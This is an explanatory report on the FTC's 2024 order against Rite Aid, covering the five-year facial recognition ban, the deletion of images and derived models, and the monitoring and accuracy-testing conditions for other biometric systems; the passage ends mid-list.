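# The FTC's Rite Aid order: the five-year facial recognition ban and the safeguards it requires

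## What the order is, why it was made and whom it binds

In March 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance in its stores for five years. The ban is the first provision of a 29-page order. The order also requires Rite Aid to delete the images it gathered and any software developed from them, and to meet a list of conditions before it uses any other system that monitors shoppers using data about their bodies or behaviour.

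The order settled a lawsuit alleging that Rite Aid had run a face-matching watchlist for years without reasonable safeguards, and that staff had confronted shoppers who had done nothing wrong as a result. The FTC had dealt with facial recognition before, but according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus*, this was its first enforcement action over alleged algorithmic bias under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which gives the agency its general consumer protection power.

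### The watchlist and the allegations

Watchlist facial recognition uses cameras to capture a live image of every shopper and software to compare it with a gallery of stored photographs. Adding a person's photograph to the gallery is called enrolment. The software gives each comparison a confidence score, which is higher the more strongly it rates the two images as showing the same person. Staff receive an alert when a score exceeds a threshold chosen by the company. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives, which are alerts that wrongly identify a shopper as someone in the gallery, while raising it lets more enrolled people pass undetected.

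Rite Aid used such a system in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020, according to the FTC's announcement of the case. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) said that Rite Aid enrolled at least tens of thousands of people, mostly because it believed they had stolen or tried to steal from a store, and that it trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". The pictures came from security cameras, employees' phones and sometimes photographed driving licences, and the company generally kept them indefinitely.

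When the software found a match, store employees received an alert on a company phone showing the enrolled image, the live image and an instruction. They generally did not receive the confidence score, so they could not tell a strong match from a marginal one. For most enrolments the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant approaching the person, asking them to leave and calling the police if they refused. Rite Aid did not tell shoppers about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it to shoppers or the press.

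The system generated thousands of false positives, and employees acted on many of them. The FTC alleged that they followed shoppers, searched them, ordered them out before they could buy medicines, accused them of theft in front of their children or employers, and called the police. In one case staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother missed work because the child was so distressed. Rite Aid also used facial recognition disproportionately in areas where white people were not the largest group. These areas had about 20 per cent of its stores but about 60 per cent of the stores with facial recognition.

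Rite Aid said on the day of the settlement that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations. It described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores, and said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating.

The two accounts are closer on scale than they sound. The complaint mentions one enrolment that set off alerts in over 130 stores, "a majority of all locations using facial recognition technology", so the total at the time was below 300. That is hundreds of stores, but a small part of a chain with thousands. The word "pilot" is harder to defend. The FTC says Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few stores, then expanded it and later changed vendors, and that the whole programme lasted about eight years. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid stopped only when it learned that press coverage was about to appear.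 Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) recounts that Reuters published an investigation in 2020.

The allegations are the FTC's account of the evidence, and no court ruled on whether they were true. In the settlement, Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied them, except that it admitted the facts that gave the FTC jurisdiction.

### The legal charge

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC charged that Rite Aid's use of facial recognition was unfair, not that it was deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

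The complaint describes the injuries in detail. Its argument that shoppers could not reasonably avoid them relies largely on secrecy, since a shopper who does not know about the cameras cannot choose another pharmacy. It covers the third part of the test in a single sentence, asserting that the benefits did not outweigh the harms. It does not estimate how many thefts the system prevented, and both sides would probably have had to produce an estimate at a contested trial.

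The charge was also limited to using facial recognition "without taking reasonable steps" against the harm that false positives were likely to cause. The FTC did not claim that facial recognition in shops is unfair in itself. It listed five failures: Rite Aid did not assess the risks to consumers, test accuracy before deployment, keep poor-quality images out of the gallery, properly train or oversee staff, or monitor results after deployment. Most of the order's later provisions address one of these failures.

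A second count, largely unrelated to facial recognition, concerned an order from an earlier FTC case. Rite Aid had settled that case in 2010, after journalists found pharmacy labels and job applications in open dumpsters behind its stores in at least seven cities. The order required a comprehensive information security programme, which included choosing service providers capable of protecting personal information and binding them by contract to do so. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had neglected this duty since at least 2017. It said the company had given personal information to more than 420 providers, had often vetted them by telephone without keeping records, and had signed numerous contracts with few or no security terms. Outside assessors had warned the company about some of these problems in January 2020 and again in January 2022.

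### From complaint to order, and how long it lasts

The settlement took three steps because Rite Aid was already under a 2010 FTC order, from a case that began with discarded pharmacy labels. On 19 December 2023 the FTC filed its complaint and the proposed settlement in the federal court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Rite Aid had been in bankruptcy since October, so the bankruptcy court also had to approve the deal. On 26 February 2024 Judge Kelley B. Hodge entered the stipulated order (the court order), in which, as the FTC later recorded, Rite Aid agreed to the reopening of the 2010 case and to new terms. On 5 March 2024 the FTC reopened that case, Docket C-4308, and issued the new Decision and Order (the order), which replaces the 2010 order entirely.

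The FTC's *Decision and Order* takes effect on the day the agency publishes it on its website as a final order, and the five-year ban runs from that day. The document shows its date of issue but not its date of publication, so the ban's end can only be estimated as around March 2029. The exact day depends on any gap between the two dates.

The order lasts twenty years from the date it was issued, until 5 March 2044. If the government goes back to federal court alleging a violation, the twenty years start again from the date of that complaint, unless the case fails. Such a lawsuit would not extend the five-year facial recognition ban, because the restart does not apply to provisions with terms shorter than twenty years.

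The 2010 order was due to end in November 2030, but it had a similar renewal clause, and the December 2023 complaint alone would have extended it to December 2043. The order Rite Aid accepted in 2024 covers about the same period but imposes much more demanding duties.

### What the order covers

The order's scope depends on two definitions. An "Automated Biometric Security or Surveillance System" (automated biometric system for short) is software that uses biometric information about consumers to generate an output about them for a security or surveillance purpose. Software meets this definition even if a person helps with the analysis. A facial recognition or analysis system is an automated biometric system that analyzes faces. The five-year ban covers only facial systems, so Rite Aid may still use voice or gait systems, subject to the order's conditions.

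| Term | Meaning in the order | Example from Rite Aid's stores |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric information | Data that depict or describe a person's physical, biological or behavioural traits, such as face, fingerprints, voice, genetics, gait or typing pattern | Photographs and camera images of shoppers |
| Output | A match, alert, prediction, calculation or other result that a machine generates from biometric information | The match alert, and the confidence score behind it |
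| Inaccurate output | A false, misleading or incorrect output, including false positives and false negatives | An alert about the wrong shopper |
| Gallery | A collection of biometric samples that a company keeps for comparison with new ones | The watchlist |
| Operator | An employee, contractor, service provider or other agent whose job includes running or overseeing the system | Store security staff with access to the alerts |

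The ban depends on a system's purpose as well as its technology. "Security or surveillance" covers theft, fraud and other misconduct, the tracking of people's location or behaviour, and access to places, goods, information, systems or networks. On a plain reading, the ban would cover a feature that let customers log in to Rite Aid's website with their faces, even though people wouldn't normally call that surveillance. It probably would not cover an app that showed customers how a lipstick would look on them, as long as the company used the app for nothing else.

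The order's definition also excludes ordinary security cameras, as long as nobody uses their pictures to generate an output. It excludes systems that identify Rite Aid's own workers on the job and systems that health professionals use exclusively in giving medical care, but only with affirmative express consent. That consent must be specific, informed and freely given after a clear disclosure separate from any privacy policy, and closing a pop-up window does not count.

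### Whom it binds

The order names Rite Aid Corporation and its wholly owned subsidiary Rite Aid Hdqtrs. Corp., and extends to their subsidiaries, divisions, successors and assigns. Its duties apply across every "covered business", meaning those two companies and any other business they control or majority-own. Rite Aid could not escape the ban by moving the cameras to an affiliate or hiring someone else to run them, because the FTC also prohibited using the technology "through an intermediary" or assisting in its use. The coverage of "successors and assigns" began to matter in practice when Rite Aid closed its stores in 2025.

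The two vendors that supplied the technology are not parties to the order, and the FTC's complaint does not name them. Reuters identified them in 2020 as DeepCam and FaceFirst, according to the trade publication Retail Dive. Some provisions, including the one on deletion, also bind anyone who acts in concert with Rite Aid and has actual notice of the order.

The order does not bind other retailers, but it is a guide to what the FTC considered reasonable at the time. Mayer Brown advised companies to check their biometric practices, staff training and vendor contracts against the FTC's May 2023 policy statement on biometric information.

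### Why Rite Aid paid nothing

The settlement included no fine or compensation for the shoppers whom staff had wrongly accused. Asked about this, an FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had "eliminated one of the commission's best tools for obtaining monetary relief".

The decision was *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about payday loans. According to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), a lower court had ordered the defendant to pay $1.27 billion, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency seek an injunction directly in federal court, but the justices held that it does not let the court award restitution (money back to consumers) or disgorgement (the surrender of unlawful gains). To obtain those, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*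 (2021), the agency must first win a cease-and-desist order in its own administrative proceedings and then use Section 19. The FTC brought the Rite Aid case under Section 13(b), so the decision explains the lack of compensation. Even under the old law, restitution would have suited the case poorly, because shoppers thrown out of a store had usually paid nothing that a court could order Rite Aid to refund.

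The Supreme Court's ruling does not explain the lack of a fine, because it did not affect Section 5(l) of the FTC Act, which provides civil penalties for each violation of an existing FTC order. The trade outlet Direct Selling News lists Section 5(l) and Section 19 as the two remaining ways to obtain money under the Act. Penalties were available in principle for the second count, the alleged breach of the 2010 order, but not for the facial recognition count, which alleged no breach of an order. The FTC did not ask for them. It pleaded the breach as another unfair practice and requested a permanent injunction, plus any further relief the court thought proper.

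Bankruptcy is probably part of the reason the FTC did not fine Rite Aid, though the spokesperson did not mention it in the reply printed by Retail Dive. The law allows a regulator to keep suing a company in bankruptcy, and the FTC relied on that exception in its complaint, but the exception does not cover collecting a money judgment. A penalty would have become one more claim on a company that could not pay its existing creditors, while an injunction could bind it at once. Rite Aid paid no FTC fine in 2010 either. *Rite Aid settles FTC charges* (2010) records that the $1 million it agreed to pay then went to the US health department under a parallel settlement. Section 5(l) also applies to the 2024 order, so any later breach would expose the company to penalties that it did not face for the original facial recognition programme.

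## Stopping facial recognition and deleting the images and models

Rite Aid said it had stopped using facial recognition more than three years before the settlement, so the effect of Provision I was to prevent it from starting again. Provision II covered the photographs left from the old programme, anything built from them, and the copies held by other companies.

### What the ban prohibits

The order in the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation* bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition in retail stores, in retail pharmacies and on online retail platforms for five years. The ban also covers using the technology through an intermediary and helping anyone else to use it.

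The ban also stops Rite Aid from assisting with facial recognition in other companies' stores. If its security department gave the old watchlist to another chain to run, that would count as assisting. A face scanner at a warehouse gate falls outside the ban because it is not in a shop, a pharmacy or an online store. The FTC's complaint (2023) mentioned that one of Rite Aid's vendors had also contracted to supply other biometric technology for Rite Aid's distribution centres.

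The ban is harder to apply in shared buildings. Suppose a shopping centre's landlord runs face-matching cameras and phones the Rite Aid branch inside when a suspected thief arrives. Although Rite Aid didn't install the system, it is arguably using it through an intermediary if its staff act on the calls. If it gives the landlord pictures of suspects, it is assisting in the system's use. If it does neither, the landlord's cameras are probably not its responsibility under the order.

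A company in Rite Aid's position could classify each system by answering six questions:

1. Does the software use data that depict or describe consumers' bodies or behaviour? An ordinary photograph is enough.
2. Does it generate an output about those people, such as a match, score or inference?
3. Is any part of its purpose security or surveillance, including control of access to goods or accounts?
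4. Does it use faces?
5. Does it operate in a store, a retail pharmacy or an online retail platform?
6. Is it free of the exclusions for identifying staff at work and for giving medical care, both of which require affirmative express consent?

If the answer to all six questions is yes, the ban covers the system. If the only "no" is to the question about faces, Rite Aid may use the system, but only under the order's conditions for other automated biometric systems.

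| System | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cameras whose recordings staff watch | Allowed | Text: nobody uses the images to generate an output |
| The same recordings put through face-search software after a theft | Banned | Text: the exclusion for cameras no longer applies |
| Face identification of staff, with consent | Allowed | Text |
| Face identification of staff, without consent | Probably banned in stores | Interpretation: employees would have to count as "consumers" |
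| Face login to a shopping account, run by Rite Aid or its supplier | Banned | Text: the system controls access to information or systems |
| Login through the face check built into a customer's phone | Probably allowed | Interpretation |
| Covert face analysis that follows shoppers for marketing | Banned | Text: tracking without consent is surveillance |
| A screen that guesses a passer-by's age and discards the image | Unclear | Interpretation |
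| Voice or gait recognition against theft | Allowed under conditions | Text, unless the software also uses faces |

The order may cover facial recognition used on employees, even though its definition refers to systems that analyse "individual consumers". The order has an exclusion for staff who consent, which it would not need unless employees can sometimes count as consumers. A company would therefore be unwise to assume that the definition leaves employees out.

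The ban would cover a face login even if customers consented to it. The order treats tracking as surveillance only when it happens without consent, but it sets no such condition for controlling access. The ban would also cover software that estimates a customer's age from their face before selling alcohol, since that controls access to goods. Someone who read only the FTC's press release, which describes a ban on facial recognition "for surveillance purposes", could easily miss that both uses are covered.

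A phone's built-in face check is different because the phone does the comparison itself and would send Rite Aid no face data, only confirmation that the owner had unlocked it. Rite Aid would not have chosen the face check, and the customer could usually enter a code instead, which weighs against any argument that the phone is an intermediary.

Marketing software is the most doubtful case. If it follows a person from aisle to aisle without consent, it is tracking their location, which is clearly surveillance. A screen that estimates a person's age and immediately deletes the estimate does not follow anyone, and the person may not be identifiable. But the order's list of surveillance activities is open-ended, and a system that records how shoppers react to a display is observing their behaviour, so a cautious company would treat such software as banned.

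A face check at the prescription counter could qualify for the medical exclusion if a pharmacist supervised it, the patient consented and Rite Aid used it exclusively to provide care. If the company also used the check to catch prescription fraud, the exclusion would no longer cover that use.

Once the ban ended, facial recognition would be subject to the same conditions as voice and gait recognition. Rite Aid agreed to set up a monitoring program if it later seeks to use such systems for certain purposes, according to *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* on the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

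### Deleting the images

Provision II gave Rite Aid 45 days from the order's effective date to delete all photos and videos of consumers that it had used or collected in connection with facial recognition, along with "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". Rite Aid then had to confirm the deletion to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

The 45-day deadline fell on 19 April 2024 and the 60-day deadline for contacting outside recipients fell on 4 May, counting from the order's issue on 5 March. These are the earliest possible dates, because any gap between issue and publication would have made the deadlines later.

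Because the cameras aimed to capture every shopper, the duty to delete images covers any surviving pictures of people Rite Aid never suspected, as well as those on the watchlist. The FTC alleged that alerts went out by email as well as by phone, and that employees sometimes photographed video monitors, so copies could be in many places. A thorough search would therefore include the cameras, the gallery, the alerts, employees' phones, any investigation files and the backups.

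Besides pictures, the watchlist recorded people's names and years of birth, where Rite Aid knew them, and what they had allegedly done. Provision II covers photos, videos and material derived from them, but does not separately mention these notes. A name copied from a photographed driving licence is derived from an image, but a guard's written description of a theft arguably is not. On a narrow reading, Rite Aid could therefore delete a person's images and keep the written accusation, though deleting the whole entry would avoid the dispute.

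Deletion can also harm the people the order is meant to protect. The match records contained evidence of the system's mistakes, including thousands of alerts that staff had marked as false between December 2019 and July 2020. A shopper suing over a wrongful accusation might need those records. The order partly addresses this by requiring deletion "unless prohibited by law", since a legal duty to preserve evidence could prevent Rite Aid from destroying particular images.

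If Rite Aid kept images for a lawsuit under that exception, it could not truthfully swear that it had deleted everything. It would be sensible to list the retained material and the legal reason for keeping it, block security staff from accessing it, and delete it when the legal duty ends. Provision II sets no separate deadline for that later deletion.

### What counts as derived

The order does not define "derived", and the word could cover very different things.

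A face template is a set of numbers that software calculates entirely from a photograph of a face so that it can compare that face with others. If Rite Aid had deleted the photographs but kept the templates, a compatible system could still have recognised the people on the watchlist.

It is less clear whether alert thresholds were derived from the images. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid chose its threshold in consultation with its vendors. If they adjusted it after seeing how the system performed on Rite Aid's shoppers, it was arguably derived in part from those shoppers' images, but not if they accepted a factory setting. The answer matters little, because anyone who remembers a deleted threshold can enter it again.

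Deleting a vendor's model could have much wider effects. Suppose a vendor trained its face-matching software on pictures from twenty retailers, including Rite Aid. The words "in whole or in part" would cover the entire model, even if Rite Aid had supplied only a small share of the pictures, and deleting it could disrupt the vendor's service to the other nineteen. The FTC did not allege that either vendor trained a model on Rite Aid's images, and software fully trained before Rite Aid became a customer would not be derived from them. Rite Aid would have needed to ask each vendor what it had done with the pictures.

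### Why model deletion is hard to verify

An auditor can look for a photograph by searching servers and backups, but a trained model does not contain a separate file for each picture used to train it. During training, software makes small adjustments to the model's internal numbers, called weights, in response to many pictures. Each picture's influence is spread across weights that other pictures have also shaped. Deleting the pictures afterwards does not change the weights.

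The surest remedy is to destroy the model and, if the company still needs one, train a replacement without the pictures. Machine unlearning techniques are meant to achieve the same result with less computation by adjusting the existing model, but it is hard to show that the adjusted model behaves like one that was never trained on the pictures.

An outsider can run a membership inference test, which compares a model's behaviour on pictures that may have been in its training data with its behaviour on similar pictures that were not. A clear difference suggests that the developer used the pictures. Finding no difference is only weak evidence that the developer did not use them, because one retailer's photographs may have little effect on a model trained on millions.

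The test also requires the original pictures, which Rite Aid might no longer have had by the time a vendor claimed to have removed them from a model. Rite Aid had to delete its copies by day 45 but had until day 60 to contact its vendors. Training records would be better evidence. They would list which pictures went into which version of the model, who received copies, and when the developer destroyed or replaced each one.

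To confirm the deletion, the order relies on Rite Aid's sworn statement and on written confirmations from outside recipients. It requires independent assessors for the company's information security programme, but not for the deletion.

### Copies held by others

By day 60, Rite Aid had to identify every third party, other than government entities, with which any of its businesses had shared the images or anything derived from them. These third parties probably included the two vendors.

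The FTC specified what each recipient had to get:

- copies of the complaint and the order
- written notice that the FTC alleged Rite Aid had used the information unfairly
- an instruction to delete the images and everything derived from them, with a description of the biometric information concerned
- a demand for written confirmation

Rite Aid also had to send the FTC its instructions and forward any reply within ten days of receiving it. Because the instructions had to describe the data, Rite Aid needed to inventory it before deleting its own copies.

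The weakness is that Rite Aid had to demand confirmation but did not have to obtain it. If a vendor refused, Rite Aid would forward the refusal. If a vendor ignored the letter, Rite Aid would have nothing to forward, but the FTC would still have a copy of the instruction and could follow up.

It is unclear whether the FTC could then enforce the order against the vendor. The letter would give the vendor notice of the order, but a vendor that had stopped working for Rite Aid years earlier could reasonably argue that it was no longer in "active concert or participation" with the company.

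Rite Aid did not have to tell police forces about the order or ask them to delete their copies of images. It had occasionally taken watchlist images from the police, and it had to delete its own copies of these, but the police could keep theirs. If staff had given officers a picture of a wrongly identified shopper, the picture could remain in police files with no warning that the match was false. The FTC may have wanted to avoid interfering with criminal evidence, but a notice correcting false matches would not have required the police to destroy anything.

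### Model deletion in other FTC cases

The FTC had used this remedy before. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, required the destruction of algorithms derived from the data. The agency extended the remedy to facial recognition in its 2021 settlement with the photo app developer Everalbum. According to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*, the FTC said Everalbum had deceived users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the models it had developed by using photos without consent. In 2022 the FTC obtained a similar remedy against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data.

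Everalbum had built its own models, so deleting them took away something it had gained from the photos. Rite Aid bought its technology from vendors, so any model trained on its shoppers' faces was more likely to belong to a vendor than to Rite Aid. The letters to third parties are therefore more important than Rite Aid's own deletion, but they are weakly enforced.

A 2026 case involving the dating site OkCupid shows how such a deletion can become public. In 2014, OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) describes an order that prohibits OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting how they collect and disclose personal data. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC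 on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. On 16 April, Clarifai told the office of a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai said it had not shared the data with third parties, but The Next Web noted that derived or licensed models might still exist elsewhere.

No comparable public confirmation has surfaced for Rite Aid. The FTC's case page summary for *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation* mentions neither a sworn deletion statement nor any reply from a vendor. Rite Aid may still have met the deadline, because the order required it to send these documents to the FTC, not to publish them. A freedom of information request would be the obvious way to look for them.

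## Deciding whether another biometric system may be used

Provision III requires Rite Aid to set up a monitoring program before it uses any automated biometric system that the ban does not cover. The program consists of written risk assessments, safeguards, tests and reviews, and Rite Aid must maintain it for as long as it uses the system.

The program must address the risk of physical, financial or reputational harm, stigma, or severe emotional distress, including when staff pass the system's output to the police. It must also address the risk that these harms will fall disproportionately on people of a particular race, ethnicity, gender, sex, age or disability. The evidence in Rite Aid's case concerns faces, but a voice system would raise similar questions about dialects and background noise.

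### Responsibility and risk assessment

The company first puts the program in writing and appoints a qualified employee to run it. It then conducts a system assessment, a written review of the risks to consumers. The FTC required one before a system goes into use and at least every twelve months afterwards.

The assessment covers twelve subjects. Some concern the software, including how the vendor developed it, how reliable any accuracy tests were, and whether the people in its training data resemble the shoppers it will analyse. Others concern its use in stores, including what staff or police might do after an inaccurate output, where the company plans to install the system, and whether shoppers can avoid it without losing access to the store.

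Rite Aid's own analysis was much less thorough. According to the FTC, the reaction of the media and customers was the only risk identified in an internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme after its pilot.

Rite Aid also gave priority to what it called "urban" areas and to stores on public transport routes, without considering how this would affect ethnic minorities. The complaint's figures imply that a store was about six times as likely to have the technology if it was in an area where white people were not the largest group. Even software that was equally accurate for everyone would have exposed shoppers in those areas to more false alerts. Mapping the planned stores can reveal this problem, which accuracy tests cannot detect.

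The order does not prohibit uneven deployment, so a company could install a system only in the stores with the most theft, even if those stores were all in minority areas. An outsider could judge whether the company had taken the assessment seriously by comparing its choice of stores with theft figures for the whole chain and looking for decisions it changed because of the assessment.

### Getting answers from vendors

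A retailer that buys its software needs the vendor's help to answer questions about training data and testing. The order requires Rite Aid to choose capable vendors and sign contracts that oblige them to follow the program and supply everything needed for the assessment.

The FTC quoted a clause in Rite Aid's contract with its first vendor in which the vendor made no promises about accuracy and disclaimed responsibility for "any false identification or misidentification". Rite Aid did not ask whether anyone had tested the software. When it changed vendors, it knew or should have known that the old system produced numerous false positives, yet it again neither sought nor received evidence that the new system was accurate. The second vendor's alerts described each result as a "PROBABLE match" and advised discretion.

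A disclaimer alone would not breach the order, since a vendor might reasonably refuse to guarantee results from cameras it does not control. The bigger obstacle is a vendor that will not disclose how it trained its software, because the retailer then cannot complete the assessment and will have to buy from someone else.

### Training the people who receive the alerts

Rite Aid's policy called for one to two hours of training, but in nearly all cases the company did not check or record that staff had received it. The materials mostly explained how to use the website and phone app and how to add people to the watchlist. They mentioned false positives briefly or not at all.

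The order requires documented training for every operator at least once a year. The training must cover how to judge whether an output is correct, which samples are good enough to use, and the system's known limitations. It must also cover automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

In one incident described in the FTC's complaint, an alert matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Staff called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake. The difference was obvious, which suggests that they trusted the alert without really comparing the pictures.

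Operators who see a confidence score also need to know what it means. Similarity scores are not probabilities, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) from NIST, the US government's standards agency. A score of 90 out of 100 does not mean there is a 90 per cent chance that two pictures show the same person.

Some Rite Aid employees ignored their instructions, so training would not have solved every problem. When an alert told them to observe a shopper or provide customer service, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than they recorded observing them. The order therefore requires a review of operators' actions at least once a year. The company must update its training to address repeated errors, and must stop anyone from operating the system if they increase the risk to consumers or break the order's rules.

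### Deciding who goes into the gallery

The company needs policies designed to ensure that it has a reasonable basis for each enrolment. The order does not define a reasonable basis, but a theft recorded on camera would probably qualify and a guard's hunch probably would not.

By July 2020, most entries in Rite Aid's watchlist had no name. For those entries, staff could not use the company's main identity check, which was to call out the enrolled person's name before asking a shopper to leave. The FTC alleged that employees recorded thousands of cases in which they asked people to leave because of a match to a nameless entry.

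The company must also write and enforce quality standards for the samples. Rite Aid already had sensible written standards, including even lighting, both ears visible, no glasses and a neutral expression. But an employee told the vendor that most of the enrolled images from the facial recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night, when the cameras performed worst. If Rite Aid had enforced its standards, it would have had to leave many suspects off the watchlist. The order requires the company to leave such people off, with no exception for serious offenders.

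Poor images can lead to false accusations as well as missed thieves. *Face Recognition* (2026), by NIST's Patrick Grother, showed that a comparison with an image of only 32 by 24 pixels can produce a high similarity score for two different people.

With most face search software, a larger gallery also produces more false alerts, because the software compares each shopper with every enrolled person and each comparison could produce a false match. NIST approximates the false alert rate for such software as the number of people in the gallery multiplied by the rate at which the software confuses two strangers. With 20,000 people enrolled, a false alert rate of 1 in 1,000 shoppers would require software that confused strangers only once in 20 million comparisons.

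In about eight months, Rite Aid stores received over 5,000 alerts that matched shoppers to entries made by stores more than 100 miles away. Limiting each store's gallery to people enrolled nearby would have cut false alerts without changing the software. The order requires safeguards against the risks that the assessment identifies, though it does not specifically require local galleries.

### Testing for accuracy and bias

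Rite Aid must test a system before using it and at least once every twelve months afterwards. The tests must closely replicate real conditions, including the role of operators. They must measure how often outputs are inaccurate, identify the causes, and measure any statistically significant differences between demographic groups. Rite Aid did not measure its false positive rate even during its pilot.

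The results need careful reading because a system with a low false alert rate can still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a store has 1,000 visitors a day and 1 in 2,000 is on the watchlist, so an enrolled person comes in every other day on average. If the system detects 90 per cent of enrolled visitors, it produces 0.45 correct alerts a day. If it also raises a false alert for 0.1 per cent of everyone else, that adds about one false alert a day. Only about 31 per cent of its alerts are then correct (0.45 out of 1.45).

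| Hypothetical store with 1,000 visitors a day | Correct alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 enrolled, 0.1% false alert rate | 0.45 | 1.0 | 31% |
| Same, with a 0.3% false alert rate | 0.45 | 3.0 | 13% |
| Same, with a 0.01% false alert rate | 0.45 | 0.1 | 82% |
| 1 in 200 enrolled, 0.1% false alert rate | 4.5 | 1.0 | 82% |

Most of the false alerts in the first row occur because almost everyone who walks in is innocent. A vendor could truthfully advertise a false alert rate of 0.1 per cent even though more than two thirds of the alerts were wrong.

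Testing for bias is harder because false alerts are rare. Suppose the true false alert rate is 0.1 per cent for one group of shoppers and 0.3 per cent for another. The company wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference (80 per cent power) and accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding one where none exists (5 per cent significance). The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of trials needed in each group:

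(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.003 × 0.997) ÷ (0.003 − 0.001)² ≈ 7,800

Even with 7,800 trials per group, the company would expect only about 8 false alerts in one group and 23 in the other. The trials must also be independent, so one volunteer walking past the camera a hundred times does not count as a hundred trials. Someone who resembles a person on the watchlist will probably set off the same false alert each time. The company would therefore need close to 15,600 people for two groups, and more to compare combinations such as older Black women and younger white men.

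All of them would have to give affirmative express consent. On a strict reading, the people in the test gallery would also have to consent, since the test uses their biometric information. In that case, the company could not test with its real watchlist and would need a comparable gallery of volunteers.

A company might be tempted to run a much smaller test. With 500 people in each group, it would expect one false alert or none in the first group and one or two in the second, so it would probably find no statistically significant difference even though one group's rate was three times the other's. The company could truthfully report that result, so anyone judging compliance should ask how large a difference the test could have detected.

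NIST recommends searching images in bulk offline to generate enough trials. This would save time in the store, but a retailer would still need thousands of consenting people and a separate test of how operators respond.

### What current accuracy tests show

Face recognition has improved greatly since Rite Aid stopped using it. Grother said in June 2026 that a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the gallery of enrolled photos, their enrolled photo is not too old, and the images are unaltered and of reasonable quality. But nearly everyone in a shop is missing from the gallery, and the danger for them is being falsely matched to someone who is in it.

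False positive rates still vary widely between groups. NIST searched for high-quality visa-style photos in a gallery of border photos. With one algorithm, the false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

The 200-fold gap is partly due to the gallery, which contained over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women. A retailer's gallery would have a different mix, so the retailer could not simply copy these rates into its assessment. The results are more useful for choosing between algorithms.

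Better cameras would not remove these differences, because false positive rates vary between groups even with good images, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. One possible cause is that the training data contained too few people from some groups. A retailer can choose an algorithm whose false positive rates vary less between groups or, as NIST advises, set the threshold to suit the group with the highest rate, though the system will then miss more enrolled people.

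Rite Aid could have found warning signs in its own records without recruiting volunteers. The FTC alleged that alerts were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and when the enrolled person had a typically feminine name. Low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false, but Rite Aid did not change its policies.

### Recording errors and reviewing the gallery

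Once a system is running, the company must record for each output whether it judged the output inaccurate and what operators did in response. Rite Aid's first system had no way to record outcomes. The second did, and company policy required staff to record the outcome of every alert, but they failed to do so for about two thirds of the alerts between December 2019 and July 2020.

The company must also review the gallery at least monthly. It must remove, as soon as practicable, any sample that is associated with two or more inaccurate outputs, falls below the quality standards, has passed its deletion date or was enrolled without a reasonable basis.

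A picture enrolled from the Bronx is a good test of the two-error rule. Staff added it on 16 May 2020, and by July it had set off over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5 per cent of Rite Aid's total in that period. Over 99 per cent of those alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles. The FTC said staff recorded outcomes for less than 3 per cent of the alerts, and marked every one of those as a "Bad Match".

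The rule would probably have led to this picture's removal eventually, because staff would have recorded 20 errors even if they had recorded just 2 per cent of its 1,000 alerts. But if staff record only 3 per cent of outcomes, a picture will cause about 67 false alerts on average before they have recorded two. A picture that caused 20 false alerts might stay in the gallery indefinitely.

A monthly review can also be too slow. A different enrolment, the one that matched shoppers in over 130 stores, set off more than 900 alerts in five days, which led staff to ask some shoppers to leave. If a similar burst began the day after a review, it would end weeks before the next one. But monthly reviews are only the minimum, and the company must adjust the program when it has reason to know of a problem that could make the program less effective.

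Software could detect many of these errors without waiting for staff. Rite Aid's system generated over 2,000 alerts shortly after matching the same enrolment in a place so distant that one person was unlikely to have caused both matches. An automatic rule could suspend an enrolment that set off alerts in New York and Los Angeles within an hour of each other. The rule would not catch errors confined to one city, so the company would still need staff to record outcomes.

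At least once a year, the company must assess the program and give its board the assessment, the program and any updates. The board should see how many alerts were wrong and how many have no recorded outcome, because otherwise a store that records no outcomes will appear to have no errors.

### When the company must stop

The order prohibits a company from starting or continuing to use a system in either of these situations:

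- It lacks competent and reliable scientific evidence that the system's outputs are likely to be accurate.
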